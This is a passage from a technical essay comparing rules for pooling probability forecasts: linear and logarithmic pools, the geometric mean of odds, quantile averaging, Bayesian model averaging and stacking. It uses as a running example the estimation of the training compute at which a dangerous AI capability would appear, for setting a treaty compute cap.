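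Replacing the zero with a small number helps only partly, because the pooled probability depends heavily on the number chosen. Dividing the trend-based density below 10^26 by a thousand, instead of deleting it, gives a pooled probability of about 1.6% for that range. Dividing it by a billion gives about 0.02%. These results differ about a hundredfold, and no one could defend one factor over the other.

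A source with a very narrow distribution has nearly the same effect, even if it assigns no zero probabilities. If the trend extrapolation had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would supply more than 99% of the pull on the mean, and the pool would be centred at 27.01 with a standard deviation of 0.17. Cutting the trend's weight from a third to a tenth would still leave it with 98% of the pull. De Carvalho and colleagues found the same problem in simulations that tried to learn the weights from data. When one expert's variance was tiny, almost any weight produced the same pool, so the data could not identify the right weight.

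The opposite problem appears when two sources are confident and far apart. If they are normal distributions over log10 FLOP with means of 27 and 37 and standard deviations of 1, their logarithmic pool is centred at 32, also with a standard deviation of 1. The pool puts 68% of its probability between 10^31 and 10^33 FLOP, a range to which each source gave about 0.003%. Carvalho and colleagues prove that the logarithmic pool is the only rule that always preserves log-concavity, a property that guarantees a single peak. That is convenient for computation, but with two rival models such as Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, the peak could fall at a level that neither model supports.

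### Pooling densities and pooling odds

For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool and the geometric mean of odds are the same rule. The pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of "yes", does the same for "no", and rescales the two results so they add up to one. Their ratio is the geometric mean of the odds.

For a distribution over compute, the two names refer to different operations. The analyst can pool the densities, as above. Or she can take the cumulative probability at each level of compute, treat it as the answer to a yes-or-no question ("is onset below this level?"), and average the sources' log-odds. Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds for the judgment-based forecasts in its review. Both procedures yield a valid distribution, but not the same one:

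| Probability of onset below | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool of densities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 11.3% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 28.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 47.8% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 69.7% | 94.8% | 91.7% |

At 10^27 FLOP, the two geometric rules give probabilities on opposite sides of the linear pool's because they treat the probability above that level differently. The anchor model gives 95% to onset above 10^27, the panel 69% and the trend 50%. Averaging log-odds uses only these totals, while pooling the densities also takes into account where the probability lies. Most of the anchor model's probability is above 10^30, where the trend has only about 0.1%, so pooling the densities removes most of it. The remaining probability is concentrated near 10^27, so a larger share of it falls below that level.

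*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* traces the general problem to merging several outcomes into one. For example, a coin might be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Landing heads is evidence against "fair" if the only alternative is a two-headed coin, but evidence for it if the only alternative is a two-tailed one. How strongly a toss supports "fair" over "not fair" therefore depends on what "not fair" includes. Similarly, a source's odds for "below 10^27" don't show where the rest of its probability lies, and averaging the odds loses that information.

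By contrast, switching between the FLOP and log10 scales does not change the pooled distribution, as Mennen showed in a comment on the paradox. The switch multiplies every source's density by the same function of x, and because the weights add up to one, it multiplies the pooled density by that function too.

Logarithmic pooling of densities is externally Bayesian, but averaging the log-odds of cumulative probabilities is not. With the training run at 10^26 FLOP, averaging the log-odds gives a 14.7% probability of onset below 10^27 if the analyst updates after pooling, and 13.6% if she updates before. The difference is small, but it means that she cannot cite Genest's theorem to defend averaging log-odds across a whole distribution.

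### Sevilla's case for averaging log-odds

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts of single events. For continuous quantities, he points to the pool of densities. His reasons include external Bayesianity and sensitivity to well-informed outliers. If an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider gives it one in 1,000, the plain average is about 5%, and it hardly changes if the insider says one in 10,000 instead. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability that falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Mennen objected that the example assumes the person with the extreme view knows more, which neither rule takes as an input.

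The rest of Sevilla's case is empirical. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested pooling rules on forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. It compared the rules by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median of the probabilities, and a version of it pushed further toward 0 or 1 did best. Sevilla also cites a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and the geometric mean of odds and the plain average did about equally well.

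SimonM, the commenter who had disputed Mennen's advice, compared the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which had a median of about 78 forecasters. He also computed the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
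|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |

The geometric mean of odds has the best score in every column. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule. It lowered the Brier score by 0.014 to 0.016 for the two means, while switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds lowered it by 0.006 to 0.008. On a later set of 330 questions, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the mean 0.094.

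Mennen suspected that averaging log-odds did better because the forecasts were underconfident. It usually gives a probability further from 50% than the plain average does, which would help any crowd whose forecasts are too close to 50%. Sevilla tested this by letting each average move toward 0 or 1 by whatever factor worked best for it. The two methods then had identical Brier scores, and averaging log-odds did better only on the log score. He acknowledged that he had fitted the factors to the same questions he used for scoring. Most of the advantage therefore probably comes from correcting underconfidence, and a smaller part from how averaging log-odds handles extreme forecasts.

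### What the tests leave open about the tail

All these tests scored yes-or-no questions, so they are evidence about the geometric mean of odds. None of them tested a pool of densities.

These tests also provide little evidence about low probabilities. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. In Sevilla's simulations, the two averages typically differed by no more than three percentage points in that range, but the gap could reach 18 points when individual forecasts ran from 0.7% to 99.2%. The Metaculus forecasts in SimonM's test ran from 1% to 99%, so the test could not include a forecast of one in 1,000.

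The scores are also poor at distinguishing good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecast of 3% is three times too high but worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004. An analyst would need about 400 such questions for the difference to reach two standard errors. She has no resolved questions about the onset of a dangerous capability, and the first will resolve too late to help set the cap.

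The tests also averaged forecasts from crowds of people who had studied the same question and could weigh any arguments they liked. A treaty body has only a handful of sources, and some of them are models that include only the factors their builders chose. The Metaculus results are therefore a good reason to average log-odds within an expert panel, but they only weakly support doing the same with an anchor model and a trend line.

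### Objections from the comments

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the right average depends on how the probability will be used. He imagined a choice between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble for 500, where one expert puts the chance of winning at 10% and another at 0.1%. The plain average is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so the chooser should take it. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5, so she should refuse. If the pessimist instead puts the chance at one in a billion, the geometric mean makes the gamble a bad choice even for a prize of 500,000. Ord found this absurd, because one of the two experts still puts the chance of winning at 10%.

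In another of Ord's examples, one surveyor puts the chance that a holiday rental will collapse on any given night at 50%, and a second puts it at one in ten trillion. Nuño Sempere replied that competent forecasters almost never disagree that much, and that when they do, either one of them has decisive information or something has gone badly wrong. He added that if the second surveyor would bet heavily at those odds, his estimate deserves a lot of weight. Ord answered that scientific experts often report such tiny probabilities. They calculate a figure like 10^−12 from a model and state it as the probability, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

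Ord's description fits trend extrapolation closely. In the running example, the trend gives onset below 10^22 FLOP a probability of about one in 3.5 million, entirely because the distribution is assumed to be normal. Sempere's defence relies on forecasters having thought about their own fallibility and being willing to bet money on the result, so it doesn't apply to a fitted curve.

Ord also gave an example in which every average fails. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately report a 50% chance that C will win. Either of them would have reported 0% if they held the king, so C must have it and the right answer is 100%. No rule that uses only the two reported numbers can get from 50% and 50% to 100%, so the analyst has to know what each person saw.

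Sevilla changed his advice after another commenter raised the argument for the plain average that assumes one source is right. He now recommends averaging probabilities across models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and averaging log-odds across people who have each weighed all the considerations. A treaty body following this advice would average log-odds across its panel members, and average probabilities across rival models such as the lifetime and evolution anchors. The advice does not settle how to combine the panel with the models, because the panel members may have drawn on those same models.

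## Averaging the compute figures: quantile averaging

The linear and logarithmic pools both start from a level of compute and combine the probabilities that the sources attach to it. Quantile averaging starts from a probability and combines the levels of compute. The analyst finds the level below which each source puts 5% of its probability and averages those levels on the log10 scale. She then does the same for 50%, 95% and every other probability:

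Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p)

People often average quantiles without thinking of it as a pooling rule, for example when they average the low, central and high estimates from several reports. AI forecasters often take the median of the quantiles instead of the mean. The aggregate in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is the median of the forecasters' medians, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the year by which "the median expert" sees a 50% chance of an event. Statisticians also call quantile averaging the Vincent average, a name for which Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, cite Vincent's 1912 doctoral thesis.

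A normal distribution has quantiles Q(p) = mean + z(p) × standard deviation, so averaging the quantiles of normal sources gives a normal distribution with the average mean and the average standard deviation. In the running example, the pooled distribution has mean (32 + 27 + 28)/3 = 29 and standard deviation (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2.

| Source (log10 FLOP) | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|
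| Anchor model | 27.07 | 32 | 36.93 |
| Trend extrapolation | 25.36 | 27 | 28.64 |
| Expert panel | 24.71 | 28 | 31.29 |
| Quantile average | 25.71 | 29 | 32.29 |

This pool gives a 15.9% probability of onset below 10^27 FLOP. The geometric mean of odds gave 22.0%, the linear pool 28.5% and the logarithmic pool 34.5%.

### Exponents and raw FLOP

The analyst has to average the exponents. Averaging the three medians in raw FLOP gives (10^32 + 10^27 + 10^28)/3, or about 3.3 × 10^31, which is almost exactly a third of the anchor model's figure because the other two sources contribute only about 0.01% of the total. If the trend's median fell a thousandfold, to 10^24 FLOP, the raw average would drop by 0.001%, while the average of the exponents would fall from 29 to 28.

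*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found the same problem with averages of dates when it re-analysed the survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2023. The researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. Their median answer was 70 years, and their mean answer was about 784,000 years.

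The linear and logarithmic pools give the same distribution on a raw or log scale, but quantile averaging does not, so an analyst who uses it has to defend the choice of scale. The log scale is easy to defend for onset compute because the estimates are mostly products of several uncertain factors, whose errors multiply.

### The same mean with less spread

Both methods can be described as drawing a percentile at random, say the 20th, and reading off each source's compute at that percentile. The linear pool then keeps one of the three readings, chosen at random, while the quantile average keeps their mean. The resulting distributions have the same mean, but the quantile average never has the larger variance, because high and low readings can offset each other when averaged. This follows from the fact that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

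In the running example, the linear pool's variance of 9.33 is the sum of the quantile average's variance (4), a contribution from differences between the sources' standard deviations (0.67), and a contribution from disagreement between their means (4.67). Quantile averaging leaves out the last two. If the anchor model's mean were 40 instead of 32, the quantile average's centre would move to 31.67, but its standard deviation would still be 2.

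Cooke (2022) shows in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* that quantile averaging takes the harmonic mean of the sources' densities, with each density evaluated at its own source's quantile. At the medians, the densities in the running example are 0.133, 0.399 and 0.199. Their harmonic mean is 0.199, the peak of a normal curve with standard deviation 2.

Like the linear pool with fixed weights, quantile averaging gives different results depending on whether the analyst updates before or after pooling. After a training run at 10^26 FLOP produces no danger, for example, the probability of onset below 10^27 FLOP is 9.8% if she pools first and about 8.3% if she updates each source first. Quantile averaging also requires every source's quantiles, so it cannot include a panel that answered only one question about 10^27 FLOP. A panel member who gives a 40% chance that no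 amount of compute will produce the capability has no 70% quantile to average.

### When cancelling disagreement helps

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) gives the main theoretical defence of quantile averaging. It proves that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always a narrower distribution. A narrower distribution is useful only if it remains calibrated, and averaging the probabilities of calibrated sources (the linear pool) gives a distribution that is too wide.

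Suppose ten forecasters each give a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation of 2, but their centres have independent random errors, also with a standard deviation of 2. The average of the ten centres will typically miss the correct centre by 0.63, so a forecast built around it should have a standard deviation of about 2.1. Quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 2, while the linear pool gives about 2.8 because it counts the forecasters' errors as uncertainty about the world.

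The 2013 paper also argues that averaging the quantiles of normal distributions gives another normal distribution, whereas a linear pool of them can have several peaks. If the truth has the same shape as the sources, keeping that shape can improve the forecast even when the linear pool is already too narrow. The paper tests this on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the linear pool was too narrow and when it was too wide.

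Cooke's evidence counts against quantile averaging. He compared it with equal and performance-based weighting of the experts' distributions, using data from 49 expert-judgment studies. Quantile averaging gave the most informative results on average, but it was less statistically accurate. A test at the 5% level should reject an accurate method in two or three of the 49 studies, but it rejected the quantile average in 28. The Classical Model, which weights experts by their performance, combines distributions instead of quantiles, according to TU Delft's *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles*.

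These results need not conflict. Economic forecasters work largely from the same published statistics, so much of their disagreement may be noise. Experts in other fields may disagree because they hold different theories, or they may be overconfident, and averaging their quantiles corrects neither problem.

### Tests on epidemics

Epidemiologists regularly combine forecasts from many teams, and some average quantiles for practical reasons. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* did so because the teams had submitted only quantiles, and a linear pool is hard to compute from those.

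*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge et al., 2023) reports simulated outbreaks that test when each rule is suitable. Four models, each with a different transmission rate, predicted a year of infections in a population of 1,000. In one setup, two models assumed that immunity lasts and two assumed that it wanes. The researchers generated 1,000 outcomes under each of ten versions of the truth. They scored the pooled forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole distribution with the outcome.

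For total cases, the linear pool did better on 84% of the outcomes. The total cannot exceed 1,000 if immunity lasts, but if it wanes, the disease can become endemic and cause 1,500 to 2,000 cases. The quantile average put one of its peaks between 1,000 and 1,500, in the gap between these ranges.

Waning immunity had little effect on the number of cases in the worst week, so the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging did better on 54% of those outcomes, and on 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. Because the researchers defined the truth themselves, these percentages illustrate what each rule assumes, but an analyst cannot use them to judge how often the assumption holds.

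Shandross and colleagues used real forecasts of weekly influenza hospitalizations in the United States, made by 42 models over two seasons at horizons of one to four weeks. They checked how often the outcome fell inside each pool's 50% and 95% intervals. They also computed the weighted interval score, which penalizes wide intervals and misses, so lower scores are better.

| Rule | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval | Weighted interval score |
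|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 57.4% | 96.0% | 34.4 |
| Median of quantiles | 47.8% | 81.1% | 37.7 |
| Mean of quantiles | 46.1% | 77.9% | 39.5 |

The 95% intervals from averaged quantiles missed 22% of outcomes, when they should have missed 5%. The individual models were overconfident too. Even for the three with the best scores, the 95% intervals contained only 70% to 85% of outcomes. Averaging quantiles averages the widths of the models' intervals, so it preserves overconfidence they share. The linear pool's extra width happened to correct this overconfidence, but it also made the 50% intervals too wide.

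The linear pool gained most in the second season, which had a large, unusual peak, and the quantile rules did better in calmer periods. The record covers only two seasons, and the coverage figures count misses above and below the interval together, whereas a cap depends only on the lower side.

Shandross and colleagues recount that the hubs that collected COVID-19 forecasts chose different methods for different horizons. For forecasts a few weeks ahead, which sometimes combined more than 40 models, the main ensemble used the median of the quantiles because it was robust to changes in individual models' performance. For longer-term projections, with as few as four models, a trimmed linear pool did best because the models were more overconfident. This method drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each level before averaging. Estimates of onset compute are more like the longer-term projections,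 because there are few sources and they extrapolate far beyond their data.

### Sources five orders of magnitude apart

When nobody can check an averaging rule against outcomes, Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing it based on what the disagreement between sources represents. If each source describes a different way the world might be, the disagreement is real uncertainty, which the linear pool keeps. Quantile averaging is better when the sources are noisy estimates of the same distribution, because it removes disagreement that resembles sampling error.

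The anchor model and the trend extrapolation in the running example have means five orders of magnitude apart. The trend's standard deviation is 1, so refitting the line to a slightly different set of AI models would not plausibly move its mean from 27 to 32. The gap comes from different assumptions about what determines the compute requirement. Averaging their quantiles gives a mean of 29.5 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts 38% of the probability between 10^28.5 and 10^30.5 FLOP. The trend gave that range 7% and the anchor model 19%. As in the outbreak simulation, the averaged distribution is most concentrated in a region between two rival accounts.

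Even if all the disagreement were noise, a standard deviation of 2 would be too small. The three means have a sample variance of 7, so if their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 7/3, or 2.33. Adding this to the pool's variance of 4 gives a standard deviation of about 2.5, which raises the probability of onset below 10^27 FLOP from 16% to 21%. Leaving out the error in the average might be tolerable with ten sources, but with three that error is a large part of the uncertainty.

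Noise is a better explanation for disagreement within a group of similar sources. Suppose the panel had three members with means of 27, 28 and 29, each with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging their quantiles gives a standard deviation of 2, and a linear pool gives 2.16. Howerton and colleagues note that analysts may need one rule within such a group and another between groups. Here, analysts would average quantiles across the panel's members and then combine the panel, the trend and the anchor model in a linear pool. The choice of rule within the panel hardly matters in this example, because the two rules differ substantially only when sources are far apart, and noise is then a less plausible explanation.

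Howerton and colleagues warn that using a linear pool when it is the wrong method exaggerates extreme outcomes and may prompt needlessly drastic action, while wrongly using a quantile average can leave decision makers unprepared. For onset compute, wrongly using a quantile average would usually make a cap too high.

### Reanalysing a survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the survey that Adamczewski re-analysed, also illustrates the effect of fitting whole distributions to a few stated points and then pooling them. It covered 2,778 researchers. For each milestone, half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it, and the other half gave probabilities for three fixed dates. The published analysis fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to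 each person's three points. It then averaged the probabilities year by year, which is a linear pool.

A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually cannot match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that matched all three answers, and the pooled forecast barely changed, whereas changing the pooling rule had a much larger effect.

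That result is less reassuring for a cap than it seems, because respondents who worked from fixed probabilities gave no point below 10%. Their 5% and 1% points come entirely from the fitted curve. A panel on onset compute should ask for the low quantiles directly.

Adamczewski chose the median. He could not usefully average the years, because huge answers dominated the mean, and he could not take the geometric mean of odds, because many of the fitted probabilities were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. The median gives the same result whether applied to probabilities or to years. He suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves it under certain conditions. With an odd number of sources, the equivalence holds because the median probability by 2050 is at least 20% exactly when more than half of the sources put their 20% point at or before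 2050.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Published method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's version also merges the two questions, so the table does not isolate the effect of using the median. But for every milestone he plotted, the median gave a narrower distribution than the mean, with later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. For the early years, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which raise the mean but have little effect on the median. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and said he chose it for convenience.

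The same thing happens in the lower tail of the running example. The trend gives a 0.1% probability of onset below 10^24 FLOP, the anchor model 0.4% and the panel 2.3%. The median is 0.4%, and the linear pool gives 0.9%. The panel could raise its figure to 20% without changing the median.

The survey contains both kinds of disagreement. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered near 0 and near 1, which looks more like two rival views than noise around one estimate. But wording also had a large effect. Respondents asked for probabilities at fixed years gave systematically later forecasts than those asked for years at fixed probabilities. The gap between tasks and occupations persisted in AI Impacts' next round, in December 2024. The 50% dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A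 treaty body could ask each panel member both for FLOP at stated probabilities and for probabilities at stated levels of FLOP. The analyst could then average out each person's inconsistencies before deciding how to pool different people's answers.

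## Letting evidence set the weights: Bayesian model averaging

In the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and quantile averaging, the analyst chooses the weights beforehand. Bayesian model averaging calculates the weights from how well each source predicted the available data, and uses them in a linear pool.

The analyst starts with a prior probability P(Mₖ) for each model, her probability that it is the true one before she looks at the data y. The marginal likelihood P(y | Mₖ) is the probability that the model gave to those data. If the model has adjustable parameters, this is an average over all their possible values, weighted by how plausible each value was before the data came in. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the model's posterior probability:

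P(Mₖ | y) = P(Mₖ) × P(y | Mₖ) ÷ Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) × P(y | Mⱼ)

These posterior probabilities are the weights of the pool:

F(x) = Σₖ P(Mₖ | y) × Fₖ(x | y)

If two models start with equal weights, and the first assigned a 60% probability to what happened while the second assigned 20%, their weights become 75% and 25%. The data also update each model's distribution to Fₖ(x | y).

### What the method requires

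Bayesian model averaging requires every model to predict the same data. A trend extrapolation predicts benchmark scores, an anchor model has no implications for benchmarks, and most expert panels forecast dates. The trend's good fit to past scores is therefore no reason to shift weight to it from the other two, which made no predictions about those scores. Onset compute is the only quantity that all three sources predict, so the usable evidence consists of training runs that did or did not produce the dangerous capability.

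The sources must also have made their predictions before the evidence arrived. A panel that meets after a safe run of 10^26 FLOP will already have ruled out onset below that level. It would then get full credit for "predicting" the safe run, while the anchor model and the trend extrapolation would lose weight because they had given that outcome a lower probability.

The last requirement is that one of the models is true. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three cases. In the M-closed case, one of the candidates is the true model, but nobody knows which. In the M-complete case, the analyst has a fuller model she believes but uses simpler candidates because they are easier to compute or explain. In the M-open case, she knows that none of the candidates is true but cannot write down a true model. Bayesian model averaging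 suits only the M-closed case. Onset compute is clearly M-open, since nobody thinks that a brain analogy or a straight line through benchmark scores exactly describes how dangerous capabilities arise.

### When no model is true

With enough data, nearly all the weight then goes to the model whose predictions are closest to the truth. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. As the sample grows, the weight on the model with mean 3 approaches 100%, so the mean of the pooled forecast approaches 3, although a mixture of the models with means 3 and 4 could have matched the true mean.

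The weights can also strongly favour the worse model before they settle. In this example, the logarithm of the odds favouring 3 over 4 rises by 0.1 per observation on average, but its standard deviation after n observations is √n. After 100 observations, the median odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of 3, but the evidence favours 4 in 16% of samples, and by more than 20 to 1 in about 10%.

If the true mean were 3.5, the two models would be equally bad, yet the odds would still favour one of them by more than 20 to 1 in about three quarters of samples of 100. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same behaviour, in which a Bayesian becomes strongly convinced that one of two equally bad distributions is better. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), the influence of a poor prior fades as the sample grows,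 but the effect of a wrong model generally does not.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found such overconfidence in published research. A well-known macroeconomics study had compared nine models, and one of them got a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and recalculated the probabilities. In 35% of the resamples, one model got more than 99%, but which model it was varied among five. In a brain-imaging study, the published analysis left no doubt about which region received a sound signal, but some resamples conclusively supported a different region.

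They also showed mathematically that, for linear regression models, the weights vary more from sample to sample when the models make very different predictions, have a lot of flexibility that they do not share, or understate the variability of the data. They warn against representing a wide range of possibilities with a few widely separated models, as an analyst does when she pools an anchor model with a trend extrapolation.

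Marginal likelihoods are also sensitive to details that hardly affect a forecast. Yao and colleagues point out that if a parameter almost certainly lies between −1 and 1, widening its normal prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 100 barely changes the model's estimates but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly ten. A trend extrapolation would therefore lose weight if its modeller chose a very wide prior for the slope, even if the data then fixed the slope precisely.

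The weights also depend on which models are on the list of candidates. If an analyst gives every entry the same prior probability and enters a model with a small weight twice, that model's combined weight roughly doubles. She can prevent this by splitting one prior probability between the copies, but only if she notices that they are copies.

### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for the M-open case. Stacking does not ask which model is true. It looks for the weights that would have made the pooled forecast most accurate, and so finds the w that maximizes

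(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | the other data) ]

Here n is the number of outcomes, and pₖ is the density that model k assigns to outcome yᵢ when fitted to all the other outcomes. Leaving out yᵢ prevents a model from gaining weight by overfitting. Stacking scores the mixture as a whole, so it can keep two wrong models whose errors offset each other. For the same reason, adding a duplicate of a model does not change the pooled forecast.

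In one of their simulations, 15 variables influenced an outcome and each candidate model used only one of them. Stacking gave better forecasts than the alternatives, including Bayesian model averaging, even in fairly small samples. In another simulation, one candidate contained all the variables, which made it the true model. Most methods identified it once the sample was large, but Bayesian model averaging did not, because of the priors on the parameters. Including the true model among the candidates therefore doesn't guarantee good weights in practice.

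However, stacking needs many resolved outcomes, and Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples. Koliander and colleagues leave it out of their survey of pooling rules because they assume that the person combining the distributions has no outcomes to check them against. Onset compute has at most one outcome per capability. Suppose onset compute in the running example turned out to be 10^30 FLOP. The panel's density there is 0.121, the anchor model's 0.106 and the trend's 0.004. Stacking on this single outcome would give the panel all the weight because its density is slightly higher than the anchor model's. Bayesian model averaging would give much more sensible weights of 52% to the panel, 46% to the anchor model and 2% to the trend.

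An analyst could stack the sources using outcomes observed more often, such as benchmark scores at given levels of compute. But the anchor model would have no such forecasts to score, and nobody knows whether weights that work for benchmarks would also work for estimating the compute at which AI becomes dangerous.

### The evidence from safe training runs

Until a dangerous capability appears, the main direct evidence about its onset is survival, meaning that developers have trained models up to some size s (in log10 FLOP) and none has shown the capability. The marginal likelihood of source k is the probability it assigned to this evidence, 1 − Fₖ(s), which is its probability that onset lies above s.

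In the running example, suppose that all runs up to 10^26 FLOP were safe. The anchor model had given this a probability of 97.7%, and the trend and the panel had each given it 84.1%. With equal priors, the three figures add up to 2.660, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights:

| Source | Probability of safe runs up to 10^26 | New weight | Chance of onset below 10^27, given safe runs |
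|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 0.977 | 0.367 | 2.6% |
| Trend extrapolation | 0.841 | 0.316 | 40.6% |
| Expert panel | 0.841 | 0.316 | 17.8% |

The pooled chance of onset below 10^27 FLOP is 0.367 × 2.6% + 0.316 × 40.6% + 0.316 × 17.8%, which equals 19.4%. If the analyst cut off each source at 10^26 but kept equal weights, she would get 20.3%. Updating the original linear pool directly is quicker and gives the same answer, (28.5 − 11.3)/(100 − 11.3) = 19.4%.

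The weights hardly move because all three sources expected the runs to be safe. Most of the change in the estimate comes from removing the probability below 10^26. This raises the 5% point of the pool from about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 2.0 × 10^26, almost tenfold, whether or not she updates the weights. If the safe runs continue, the weights matter much more:

| Safe runs up to | Anchor weight | Trend weight | Panel weight | Onset within the next factor of ten | Same, with equal weights |
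|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.367 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 19.4% | 20.3% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.444 | 0.233 | 0.323 | 26.9% | 33.5% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0.580 | 0.101 | 0.319 | 25.2% | 43.8% |

By 10^28 FLOP, the trend extrapolation has predicted badly, and keeping its weight at a third would greatly overstate the immediate danger. But safe runs can only shift weight toward sources that put the onset of danger at higher compute. A source that gave danger zero probability would have given every safe run a probability of 1, so its weight would grow for as long as the runs stayed safe.

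Safe runs also become weaker evidence as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves about every 16 months, as in the image-recognition study that Cotra used, a safe run of 10^26 FLOP from two years ago is equivalent to a run of only about 10^25.55 FLOP with current algorithms. Using the lower figure raises the chance of onset below 10^27 FLOP from 19.4% to 23.5%. The largest run also isn't always the one that made the best use of its compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, as the title of Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* indicates.

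### When testers miss the capability

A model may have a dangerous capability that nobody has noticed. Let m be the probability that testers miss it when it is there. The marginal likelihood of "no danger seen" is then 1 − Fₖ(s) + m × Fₖ(s), which is closer to 1 for every source, so the evidence distinguishes less between them. For runs up to 10^26 FLOP with equal priors, the results are:

| Chance that testers miss it | Anchor weight | Onset already below 10^26 | Onset below 10^27 | 5% point of the pool |
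|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.367 | 0% | 19.4% | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 20% | 0.360 | 2.5% | 21.4% | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 0.349 | 6.0% | 24.3% | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100% | 0.333 | 11.3% | 28.5% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The chance m that testers miss the capability has little effect on the weights but a large effect on the lower tail. If they miss it half the time, a 5% tolerance requires a cap below the size of runs that everyone believes were safe. Testing more models does not necessarily reduce m, because laboratories that use the same inadequate test will all miss the same thing.

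### The update in Bio Anchors

The discount that Cotra applied to low levels of compute was a rougher update of this kind. Between 10^23 FLOP, below which she ruled everything out, and 10^27, where the penalty ended, she reduced it in a straight line on the log scale. In likelihood terms, the natural reading is

l(x) = (x − 23)/4 for x between 23 and 27

A requirement of 10^25 FLOP would then keep half its original density before rescaling. The penalty removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the others'.

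The share that remains after the penalty is the marginal likelihood, so Cotra was right to treat the loss as a reason to trust the lifetime anchor less. But she chose the new weights by judgment, taking the loss into account, rather than calculating them from it. She described the update against the lifetime anchor as "almost a factor of ~2", but losing 30% is a factor of only about 1.4. Her final weight of 5% would imply a prior of about 7% if the anchor had lost 30% of its probability, and about 10% if the update had been a factor of two.

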